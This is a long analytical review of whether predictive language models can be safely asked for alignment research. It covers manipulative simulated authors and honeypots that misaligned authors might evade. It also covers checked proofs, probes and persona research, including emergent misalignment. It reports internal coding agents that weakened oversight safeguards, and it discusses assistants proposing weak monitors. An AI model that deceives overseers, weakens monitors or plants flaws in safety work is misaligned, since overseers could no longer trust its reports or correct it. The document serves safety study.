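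Useful pieces may also add up to a false conclusion. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work. Much of the research is hard to check, so it will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, and a large body of AI-written results may share errors in ways that are hard to see. The correlation that lowers the risk of manipulation has this drawback because a model that works on every part of a problem may make the same mistake in all of them.

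Such a restrained method might also fall behind less careful ones. The commenter on *The Case for Predictive Models* supposes that GPT-6, trained by ordinary means and used to its full ability, could speed up safety research tenfold, while people who insisted on careful conditioning might not get the same help until GPT-8. They would have to persuade everyone to wait for GPT-8, which would be much more dangerous because it would be much smarter.

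Hudson had already agreed that bigger models are riskier, but expects companies to build them anyway and wants people to understand the dangers of powerful predictors by then. That is a good reason to study the dangers, but it doesn't answer the objection to relying on the method, that people could have had the same help earlier from a safer model.

### When other people ask carelessly

One group's restraint protects people only if other groups are restrained too. Hubinger and colleagues expect that once one group has a powerful predictor, others will soon have equally good ones. Trying a reckless prompt costs almost nothing compared with training a model. Even someone in the careful group might ask about their great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about stock prices in the year they plan to retire, and read a manipulative answer. Other users might want dangerous results. A government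 or terrorist group could ask for weapon designs from a world where war had prevented the development of advanced AI.

The leading group would therefore have to use its predictor quickly to change the situation, for instance by greatly advancing safety research or helping companies to coordinate. Meanwhile it would need strict internal rules, good security and filters to block obviously unsafe prompts. Hubinger and colleagues call this one of the largest difficulties with the approach. Lucassen and Hubinger ask whether such strategies are worth planning, since somebody else may be almost certain to cause a disaster before careful people can use them.

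Even careful use can make later requests more dangerous. People who act on predictions may do things that look strange to anyone who doesn't know why, and Hubinger and colleagues note that each strange action slightly raises a model's probability that a manipulative AI is behind events. After that, a request describing a less unlikely situation is enough to make the model predict such an AI. They recommend a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects over many odd ones with narrow effects.

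## Checking the research that comes back

Even if they request something modest, the askers can't be sure that the model predicted a human author. Hubinger and colleagues briefly consider accepting this uncertainty and looking for a safe way to use text that a misaligned AI may have written. The askers would need either a check that works no matter who wrote the text or a way to find out more about the author.

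### Proofs that a machine can check

Formal proofs come closest to being checkable without trusting the author. In a language such as Lean, every step of a proof must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program accepts or rejects the whole proof. If it accepts the proof, the theorem holds even if the author is dishonest.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues doubted that checking the research would help much, because people know how to formally verify almost none of what they want from a powerful AI. They also expected any checking system to have weaknesses, especially if people ever see the output.

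Far more can now be formally proved, at least in mathematics. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It implies that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the table's size. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that the accompanying Lean proofs certify the result well beyond the standard of a mathematics journal. Software is also becoming easier to verify. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a post on how language models are making formal verification feasible at a much larger scale.

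The askers could avoid part of the risk of reading the output by having a program run the checker, delete the proof and report only whether it passed. The author could then influence them only through which true theorems they learned. Mathematicians have been in a similar position with the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. OpenAI released an AI proof of it in October 2026, with a Lean certificate. A day later, no human appeared to have understood the proof, according to Aaronson in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

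But people usually go on to read the proof even when they have the certificate. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, started reading the paper the same night. She found it too badly written for anyone to read without an AI's help, and she asked OpenAI's Astra model to piece together some of its claims. Deleting the proof is a loss for people who want to understand why a theorem is true. If they use an AI to explain a proof by a possibly hostile author, they also have to trust the explanation, which no program has checked.

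### What a checked theorem leaves open

A proof checker can show that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are true of a real AI system or that the formal definitions mean what readers think they mean.

Suppose a predicted paper proves that agents trained with its method will act harmfully at most once in a million cases, as long as the cases resemble those used in training. Lean can confirm the derivation. But if a share q of the cases that the agents meet in use are of some other kind, the theorem allows a rate of harm as high as:

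(1 − q) × 0.000001 + q

If one case in a thousand is of another kind, this comes to about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times the stated bound. The definition of "harmful" could be just as misleading. If the paper defines a harmful action as one the monitor flags, the theorem could hold even for the flawed training method in the earlier example, where agents learned to describe their plans in harmless words.

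Leslie Valiant stated the VP ≠ VNP conjecture decades before any AI proved it, so the AI didn't choose the statement. When a safety theorem comes from a predicted textbook, the author chooses both the statement and the proof. Aaronson expects critics to dismiss the VP ≠ VNP proofs over trivial matters, such as Lean code that differs slightly from the version in ordinary language. He has no patience for such objections, and a small mismatch in an honest proof is usually harmless. But a hostile author could use a mismatch to deceive readers, by proving one statement formally and describing a more reassuring one in the text.

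The askers can protect themselves by writing the formal statement first and requesting only a proof of it. This works for a theorem about a sandbox, the closed environment that keeps a program from reaching other computers, because engineers can define what the program may do. Nobody can yet define in Lean what it means for a trained model to share people's goals. Until somebody can, checked proofs will cover only mathematics and parts of the software around an AI, and the askers will have to judge the rest some other way.

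### Making the author an offer

Jermyn's approach is to test the simulated author. Checking the proofs written by Alice, the researcher in Jermyn's example prompt, can rule out an Alice who is merely overconfident, but it can't distinguish an aligned Alice from a deceptive one, because both can produce correct proofs.

To test whether the research comes from a misaligned AI, Jermyn proposes a honeypot, an offer that a misaligned AI would accept and an aligned one would refuse. In the simplest version, the prompt describes a world where humanity surrenders unconditionally to any AI that comes forward to take control. A misaligned AI gains by coming forward, whereas an aligned one would not want to harm people that way. The askers then have the model predict what people in that world observe afterwards. If it predicts that Alice, who wrote the research, has taken over, the askers know not to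 use her work.

How much a refusal shows depends on how often a misaligned author would also refuse:

odds(misaligned | refusal) = odds(misaligned) × P(refusal | misaligned) / P(refusal | aligned)

Suppose the askers think an author is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned author always refuses. If a misaligned author would refuse only 10 percent of the time, a refusal lowers the probability of misalignment from 50 to 9 percent. If a misaligned author would suspect a trap and refuse 80 percent of the time, a refusal lowers the probability only to 44 percent.

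Jermyn therefore tries to make the offer less suspicious. Unconditional surrender by all of humanity is hard to believe, so in the next version only the leaders of one desperate country make an offer, in return for the destruction of another country. Jermyn leaves out their reasons because each added detail gives Alice another chance to notice something wrong. The broadest version specifies only that the world contains some opportunity that would benefit a misaligned AI and that an aligned one would consider harmful. Jermyn thinks such opportunities are common enough to be believable, and gives the example of poor network security around military equipment.

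A plausible offer also helps because the offer is part of the condition. If the offer has a 1 in 10 chance of occurring naturally and a manipulative AI could arrange it, including it in the condition multiplies the odds of manipulation by 10. That would exactly cancel the benefit of a test that a misaligned author fails nine times in ten.

Jermyn calls subtle defection the core problem. A misaligned Alice could never openly seize power and instead steer people towards making paperclips over a million years, so gently that each step looked like their own choice. She would refuse every honeypot, and the people in her world would report nothing unusual. People who ask a model for alignment research most need to catch an author who hides one flaw in a training method, and that author behaves in much the same way as Alice.

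The other difficulty is that the author may suspect a test. Jermyn argues that a misaligned AI can't simply commit to refusing every profitable offer, because it would then behave as if it were aligned. It needs some sign that an offer is fake. But the argument assumes that the AI wants something in its own world. The agent that Jose describes cares about the world outside the simulation, so it could refuse every offer and still be misaligned.

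Such an agent might take the factors of a particular very large number as its cue to act. Jose suggests that a prompt could supply the cue by saying that a character knows the factors, which is easy to believe. But an author who could be fooled by such a claim might also judge other matters badly. There are also too many possible cues to address one at a time, so Jose considers describing the author as someone who doubts the simulation hypothesis or refuses to act on it. That description makes the condition more specific and therefore less probable.

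One commenter on Jermyn's post argued that a model that simulates Alice's surroundings in detail can't give her facts that would take enormous computing power to produce. A model could avoid producing such facts by reasoning abstractly about what Alice would do if she saw them. But the commenter thought this would require solving several hard alignment problems, because the model would have to extend its concepts to unfamiliar situations in ways people would approve of.

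Jose thinks that inspecting an AI author's internal workings might reveal misalignment that behavioural tests might miss if the author misbehaves only when the stakes are real. The inspection could happen inside the predicted world, where researchers at DeepMind, for example, could examine the AI with advanced tools. But the people using the predictive model would see only those researchers' report, which a capable enough AI could fake.

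### Comparing textbooks from different worlds

The askers could collect work from several authors instead of questioning one. Jermyn suggests generating many versions of the alignment textbook from the year 4000, each from a world with a slightly different timeline, budget and set of restrictions, and checking them against one another. Jermyn expects this to catch any obvious failures.

Agreement between textbooks from separate worlds is good evidence that they are correct if their authors share little that could lead them to the same false claims. Honest researchers in separate worlds should tend to reach the same correct results, while unrelated misaligned AIs would have different goals and might plant different flaws. But an AI that existed before the worlds diverged could have written all the textbooks and made them agree.

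Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that such an AI exists at the point where the worlds diverge, and a 10 percent chance that a separate one arises later in each world. Suppose also that honest textbooks always agree and that a textbook by one of the later AIs never matches another. Then:

| Textbooks that all agree | Chance that a manipulative AI wrote them |
|---|---|
| 1 (nothing to compare) | 10.9% |
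| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 2.8% |

The second textbook removes most of the risk, but requiring more than two to agree makes their agreement slightly weaker evidence that they are honest. Ten worlds are less likely than two to all produce honest textbooks, while an AI that arose before the worlds diverged could write ten textbooks as easily as two. Choosing worlds that diverge early helps, because it leaves less time for such an AI to have arisen.

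The assumption that unrelated AIs never agree is probably too optimistic. A training method that leaves future systems unsupervised would suit misaligned AIs with many different goals, so several might choose the same flaw. All the textbooks also come from one predictive model. If it predicts that a clever saboteur would propose a slightly weak monitor, it may put that monitor into every manipulative textbook. It can also repeat an honest mistake in every version, as small language models do when they estimate the same number several times.

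For questions with short answers, Hubinger and colleagues suggest a majority vote across similar runs. If each run independently has a 10 percent chance of being manipulative, manipulative runs will form a majority 2.8 percent of the time with three runs and 0.9 percent of the time with five. A vote can settle which of two methods to try first but can't easily combine five long papers. It also protects people only if a single manipulative answer does no damage, but such an answer might contain an attack on the computers that collect the votes.

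Checking a sample of claims in a single text has similar limits. Askers can't compare most of the claims with real events, because the predicted worlds are imaginary, but they can check whether the predicted history unfolds the way real history does. Hubinger and colleagues recommend doing this before relying heavily on a model. They are wary of using spot checks to contain a model that is itself deceptive, because it can take the chance that nobody will check a particular output. A simulated author can do the same. If a paper's flaw is hidden in one claim and experts examine a fifth of the claims, they have at most a 20 percent chance of examining that one, and they may not recognise the flaw if they do.

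### Asking what the model represents

All these checks rely on the text. But if the model has inferred that the author is an AI, that inference should affect its internal calculations, where people might be able to detect it. Detecting it is a case of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

In the example of the diamond in the vault, people could use cases where they know the answer to train a second system, a reporter, to determine from the predictor's internal state whether the diamond is still there. But a reporter that reads off what the predictor represents would do as well in training as one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can supply the right answers for those cases.

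The hidden fact about predicted research is who wrote it. Researchers can label many documents written by today's humans and AI systems, but none written by a future AI that passed as human. A reporter trained on the labelled documents might learn to detect the model's representation of an AI author, or it might learn to recognise only the writing style of present AI systems.

Revealing the author would not be a full solution. Hubinger and colleagues would be especially excited by tools that directly change a model's understanding of the world. People could then condition the model on there being no other AIs, instead of giving it news reports that AI development had stopped, which an AI might have faked. This would resolve several of their main concerns, although they don't think the approach strictly needs such tools.

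*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how easily a reporter can go wrong outside the cases it learned from. The study used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). In two base models, a probe that had learned to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" got negated statements backwards, tending to rate the false ones as true. The activations did contain the information, since a probe trained on negated statements separated true from false perfectly. The first probe seems to have detected whether a city and a country belong together, which matches the truth only in statements without "not".

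### Reading the author from the inside

Laubrock also tested authorship detection, using German texts by humans and AI systems and six open models in their base and post-trained versions. Laubrock measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing, higher for better separation of the two groups of texts, and negative when the human texts look more AI-like than the AI texts. The probes did well, but the models' answers to direct questions often scored near or below chance. Post-training lowered d′ for these answers by 0.34 on average.

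Laubrock then trained one base model, OLMo 2 7B, on about 2,000 news texts labelled by author, and trained other copies with random labels for comparison.

| Test texts | Probes, median of all models | OLMo 2 answers, random labels | OLMo 2 answers, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles | 2.66 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Short chat messages | 1.35 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

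With correct labels, the model learned to recognise AI authors in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but became worse than chance on chat messages. Probes failed in the same way. In three of the models, probes trained on newspaper articles mostly ranked the chat messages in the wrong order. The same feature can indicate an AI author in one kind of text and a human author in another.

Simple word counts separated the texts at least as well as the probes did, so the probes may have picked up vocabulary rather than anything like a belief about the author. These models are also small. Desai and colleagues used frontier models, which named authors far more reliably. They asked each model to list the features behind its answer, with an exact quotation and a rating of the evidence's strength. Readers can check this list against the text, but can't tell from it whether those features determined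 the model's answer.

Newer tools can find things that nobody has labelled in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. The descriptions showed that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes represented that it was being tested without saying so. They also included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context. An inference about who wrote a predicted paper is similar, so the method might detect that too, but the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful to what the model is doing.

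The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic method, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In a short, preliminary report in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that filters out noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. Askers could use it to look for concepts such as deception while a model writes a predicted paper. But they would also find that concept while the model writes an honest paper about deceptive AI, a common subject in alignment research.

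*The Assistant Axis* (2026) comes closer to measuring which character a model is playing. In its experiments, a frontier model played the user in long conversations, and the researchers measured how far the tested model's activations moved from those of its usual Assistant character. The tested model stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away in conversations about therapy and philosophy, even though nobody tried to make it. A similar measure might reveal that the simulated author had changed halfway through a document. It wouldn't show whether the new author was dangerous, since an honest human scientist is also far from the Assistant.

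A complete account of how a model works would be more reassuring, but the leading teams have moved away from that goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its turn to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less. The team doesn't yet consider its tools for reading activations reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

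Even a good detector would leave a large risk after a bold request. Suppose the request has a 91 percent chance of producing a manipulative text, as in the earlier examples, and the detector catches 95 percent of manipulative texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. A text that passes still has about a 34 percent chance of being manipulative. If the initial risk is 1 percent instead, passing lowers it to about 0.05 percent. These figures apply to checking a single text. The risk is higher if people keep generating texts until one passes, because even a world full of manipulative authors will eventually produce a text that the detector misses.

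## How far the argument applies to models in use in 2026

The calculations so far assume a pure predictor. The leading models of late 2026 are heavily post-trained and answer as a named AI assistant, so anyone who asks them for alignment research already knows an AI will write it. How much of the argument still applies depends on what kind of system training produces.

### What a language model might be

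Hubinger and colleagues list nine accounts of how a language model might work inside. They set aside four that they don't expect to hold for a model that can handle general intellectual tasks at a human level. One of the four is that the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb, which they reject because people plan, and predicting planners should take some planning ability. Another is that the model pursues a stand-in for prediction, such as correct grammar. They expect further training to remove the stand-in, because a model that pursued it would eventually predict worse than one that aimed at prediction itself.

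They compare the other five by asking what "camera" each one tracks and how it gets from there to an output.

| Account | What the model tracks | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with a fixed camera | The physical process that collected its data | The likeliest next observation |
| General inductor | Every process that could have produced its data | A weighted mix of their predictions |
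| Agent minimising its training loss | What the training set contains, assuming it is being trained | The text it expects to score best |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Many future prompts and their correct continuations | Sometimes a poor prediction that makes later ones easier |
| Deceptive agent | Whatever it wants, such as the number of paperclips | The text that leads to most of it |

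The argument about simulated authors was made for the first two. A deceptive agent would be dangerous under any condition, because its own goals would determine the text. If predicting well kept training from changing its goals, it could also look like a perfect predictor throughout training.

Hubinger and colleagues describe a predictor as a kind of Bayesian network that works back from observations to hidden states of the world. A commenter on the first part of the paper called this extremely strong and did not expect it to be true. One of the authors replied that they don't expect a model to contain such a network or literally to infer backwards, and that both are only ways of thinking about how a predictor might work. The commenter had understood that about the network, but had not understood how much of the argument rested on the backward inference.

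Much of the argument depends on the model's output changing as if it had worked out who wrote the text, though the model doesn't need a network inside it to do this. There is evidence that this happens for ordinary authors, such as the Reddit imitations that Desai and colleagues collected. There is much less reason to expect it for a condition with a probability of 1 in 100,000, because training seldom tests a model on anything so strange. Bayes' rule may give a manipulative author a 99 percent chance while a real model, working partly by rules of thumb, continues the textbook with fluent filler.

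### Why the 2023 authors expected predictors

Hubinger and colleagues thought pretraining was fairly likely to produce a real predictor, mainly because prediction is a simple goal. Any model that predicts text well needs a detailed picture of the world, whatever its goal, so they count only the extra information needed to specify the goal. Predicting the next token adds almost none, while satisfying human preferences adds a lot, since even a model with a perfect picture of the world would still need to identify what counts as a preference. When the intended goal is that complicated, training may more easily find an agent that has a simpler goal and behaves well only to get through training.

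A predictive model needs a "camera", a rule for what counts as its data in unfamiliar situations, and this makes prediction more complex. A rule that excludes simulated sources takes extra information. A deceptive agent doesn't need such a rule, because it can work out at the time which answer would gain it the most power. Hubinger and colleagues suggest collecting the data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the intended camera is easy to specify.

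"Conditioning Predictive Models" gives two further reasons for optimism about pretraining. Pretraining scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward plans whose benefits come later. It also gives a model little reason to learn about its own situation, which it would have to understand before it could deceive its trainers. A commenter objected that the second reason weakens as developers clean their data more strictly, since a model that understands how they chose its text can predict that text better. Hubinger agreed that such knowledge helps in pretraining, but thought it helps less there than in reinforcement learning, where a model acts directly in the world.

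In a later online discussion, one of the paper's authors first estimated a chance of about 1 percent that pretraining or light post-training would produce a coherent deceptive agent, then raised the estimate to 5 percent. The other participant didn't accept the argument from simplicity, and asked why "the data was scraped in exactly this way" should be simpler to represent than "people rated the answers in exactly this way". They were more convinced by the argument that pretrained models have limited self-knowledge and a short horizon. Neither estimate covers the long reinforcement learning that leading models now receive.

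### Post-training as a condition

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Hubinger and colleagues judged it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, with a condition built in. They call this the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis." If it is right, developers can choose a reward that produces a safe condition. If training has produced an agent instead, changing the condition won't stop it from pursuing its goal.

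The mathematics makes the hypothesis natural for one common kind of training, in which the developer also penalises the model for moving away from the base model's probabilities. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer in the base model) × exp(reward / β)

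Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward in place of evidence. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes such training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution.

A strong reward then works like an improbable condition. If one kind of answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the base model and earns a reward 10β higher than any other, training raises its probability to about 69 percent. Suppose the reward goes to research so good that honest authors in the base model's predictions write it only with a small probability x, while manipulative ones always write something that raters find just as good. Both kinds of text earn the same reward, so training raises the odds of a manipulative author by nearly the same factor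 of 1/x as a prompt would. Because training changes the model's weights, this shift can also affect ordinary requests.

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways in which post-training could turn a predictor into an agent. First, people plan for the long term, so a model that predicts them has to contain machinery for long-term planning. Training might initially select for predicting a very helpful agent, then keep only that agent's planning, because the narrower task no longer requires a model of everyone else. Second, an agent might take less information to store than a predictor with a complicated condition. A prompt supplies the condition as input, but after RLHF the weights have to store it, which might take more information than storing a simple goal and the ability to work out what raters want. Developers could try to prevent the first by mixing ordinary text into later training or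 by using a KL penalty, so that the model has to remain a good general predictor.

Experimental results are still mixed on how far reinforcement learning takes a model from its base. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some studies that find real improvements and others that find training mostly concentrates probability on answers the base model could already give. The paper also proves that when only the final result earns a reward, any reinforcement learning method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve much on the base model.

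The order of training seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that, in mathematics experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model improved both its accuracy on a single try and its chance of being right at least once in 32 tries. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning on example answers, it improved only single-try accuracy. The first result is still compatible with conditioning, because the formula can make a very rare answer common. But it means developers can't learn what a trained model will write just by sampling its base model a few dozen times.

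### The assistant as a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) presents a more recent version of the hypothesis. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt.

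Marks and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on Claude Opus 4. They asked it what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the standard goal of misaligned AI in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal. More likely, the model drew on its training text for a goal that would explain why an AI would write such a sentence. This is a small-scale example of the original worry in a model that had already been trained as an assistant.

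The best-studied evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which models trained to do something such as write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. This largely disappears if the same code is presented as material for a security course, so the effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its author.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests whether harmful training draws on a persona already present in the model. Before any harmful training, the researchers found a small set of directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent a persona. When they removed these directions throughout the harmful training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. The more strongly they added the directions to a model that had received no harmful training, the higher the rate rose, up to 45.4 percent. Removing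 the directions from the training updates instead of the activations made almost no difference (26.6 percent). The experiment also used random directions as controls. The results are strong evidence that harmful training draws on something already in the model, but the directions came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have formed after pretraining.

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for the origin of persona vectors in 17 copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They had each copy continue stories about characters with opposing traits, such as evil and harmless, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations as a direction for the trait. They could extract working directions after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. Adding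 these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still made it show more of the trait, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones (1 means identical). The pattern also appeared in a second model, Apertus-8B.

Most of the suppression of the evil and sycophantic traits came from one stage of post-training, which used pairs of better and worse answers. The study shows that pretraining supplies material for bad characters and that post-training leaves it in place. It doesn't show whether the Assistant consists only of material from pretraining, since a direction could still steer a model that had also learned something new.

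Other results fit the argument less well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features that control misalignment in four open models. Amplifying single features raised the rate of misalignment in aligned models to as much as 62 percent. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories of villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on synthetic questions and answers with the same content did.

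Perhaps what a model writes is evidence about the character it is writing as or about, whether that is a villain in a story or the Assistant answering in its own voice. Training on text that describes the Assistant can also change it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German did so itself when told to respond as Pangolin. The effect of pretraining text may not appear until later, however. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a model given a persona from the start of training scored 52.1 percent on a test of its values, against 49.3 percent for an ordinary model, and most of the gap between the methods appeared only after post-training.

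The misaligned character isn't always coherent. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of narrowly harmful data, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Because a harmful model may identify as aligned, asking an AI author whether it is trustworthy is a poor test.

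### Where assistants stop predicting

Outside a conversation, a post-trained model often still behaves like a base model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, and continued the text as if it were part of a code file. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that the model pursues its own goals in every context.

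But they also found that Claude's preferences affect text it isn't writing as the Assistant. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, and ended the message just before the result. One task was a dice problem of a kind Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and the other was a request for help with mass poisoning. The model assigned a probability of 88 percent to "heads", which meant the dice problem, and 1 percent to "tails". The bias appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model typically stayed near 50 percent.

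A pure predictor would have no reason to favour heads or tails on the coin, so Marks and colleagues think the claim that fine-tuning is just conditioning is somewhat too strong. They add that post-trained models contain some features their base models lack, though in one study these made up less than 1 percent of features.

The coin result also undermines the advice to get the model's own probabilities before setting a condition, because an assistant's answer may partly reflect what the Assistant would prefer to happen. For example, if a similar bias multiplied the odds of a welcome event by 88, a real chance of 1 in 1,000 would appear to be about 8 percent. Askers would then think they were well above the probability floor when they were close to it. A base model would be a better source for these estimates.

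Marks and colleagues describe several views of what lies behind the Assistant, and are unsure which is right. In the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral engine, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. In the "shoggoth" view, an alien agent wears the Assistant as a mask. In the "router" view, which falls between these two, a simple mechanism chooses which character answers.

On the router view, a model can deceive people without simulating a character who intends to deceive. In one example, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. Similarly, a model might produce a flawed safety paper by switching to a less careful researcher who would sincerely overlook the flaw, in which case a search of its activations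 for signs of deception might find nothing.

Marks and colleagues also consider the possibility that the model is predicting a whole story in which the Assistant appears. If a helpful AI gradually becomes corrupt in that story, the Assistant could turn harmful without having planned to. This possibility is the closest to the 2023 argument, because the failure depends on what kind of text the model is predicting.

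They did not find that the persona account predicted behaviour any less well during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training. They expect that further expansion could give models more opportunity to acquire goals that don't belong to any character.

### What laboratories delegate to AI

OpenAI has published two reports on its use of AI in research. The first, *Research acceleration* (2026), announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. The agents write code, give technical help and monitor training runs. High-level planning makes up very little of their output, and people still set priorities and decide which ideas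 and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's second report, from November, found that agents completed more tasks without human help in October than in March. The success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

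These rates don't show how reliable the agents are at alignment research. In the September report, OpenAI measured success only on tasks where it could establish the outcome, and nobody can establish the outcome for many alignment questions. Contributions to safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, but EconoTimes explains that this count is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

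A completed task can also include something nobody wanted. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The flawed training paper described earlier would have a similar effect. The incident shows that AI systems working inside a laboratory can already damage oversight, even when nobody has asked them for future alignment research. It isn't evidence of a hidden goal, since an agent may weaken a safeguard simply because it gets in the way of a task.

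### An author nobody has to infer

When someone asks an assistant for a solution to alignment, the inference from good work to an AI author is no longer needed, and the inference from an improbable condition to a manipulative AI mostly disappears. The earlier prompts gave a model evidence that a solution existed and had convinced good judges, which is very unlikely, whereas people often ask an assistant for one. If x is close to 1, the odds of manipulation hardly change. The asker gets the Assistant's own attempt, which may be mediocre, and the prompt contains no finished solution whose origin has to be explained.

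The risk of simulating a misaligned author can return if people put the improbable evidence back in the prompt. They might paste in the opening of a textbook from 2050 with its endorsements and ask the Assistant to continue, or send the same text to the model without the chat format. In a conversation, the Assistant may treat this as a writing exercise, in which case the author is the Assistant playing a researcher. Without the chat format, the model may go back to predicting the document, though the coin experiment suggests that the Assistant's preferences could still affect its predictions. If the conditioning hypothesis is true, developers can also bring the risk back by rewarding research of a quality that honest authors rarely reach.

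The worry that an AI author's goals may shape its designs applies fully to models in use in 2026, and it requires fewer assumptions. A manipulative AI in a predicted world would need a reason to care about readers elsewhere and some way to anticipate their request, whereas a misaligned assistant shares its readers' world and receives the request directly. It could propose a weak monitor, run experiments that make the monitor look good and write the code for the next model. The chance that it would do so depends on how training shaped it. A more modest request limits the damage but doesn't lower that chance.

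The risk also adds up differently over repeated requests. If a single set of goals drives all of an assistant's work, its runs are almost fully correlated, so further requests add little to the chance of a manipulative answer. But if the assistant is misaligned, every paper it writes is suspect.

People can at least study an existing assistant before it writes the research. They can give it thousands of tasks with known answers, examine its activations and change its training. They could not do any of this with an AI from 2035 that exists only in a prediction. Describing a world without chip factories, or tossing a coin to decide whether to read the answer, does not make an existing assistant more trustworthy. Training text that describes well-behaved AI may help, as it did in the small models of Tice and colleagues, because it affects the character that post-training starts from.
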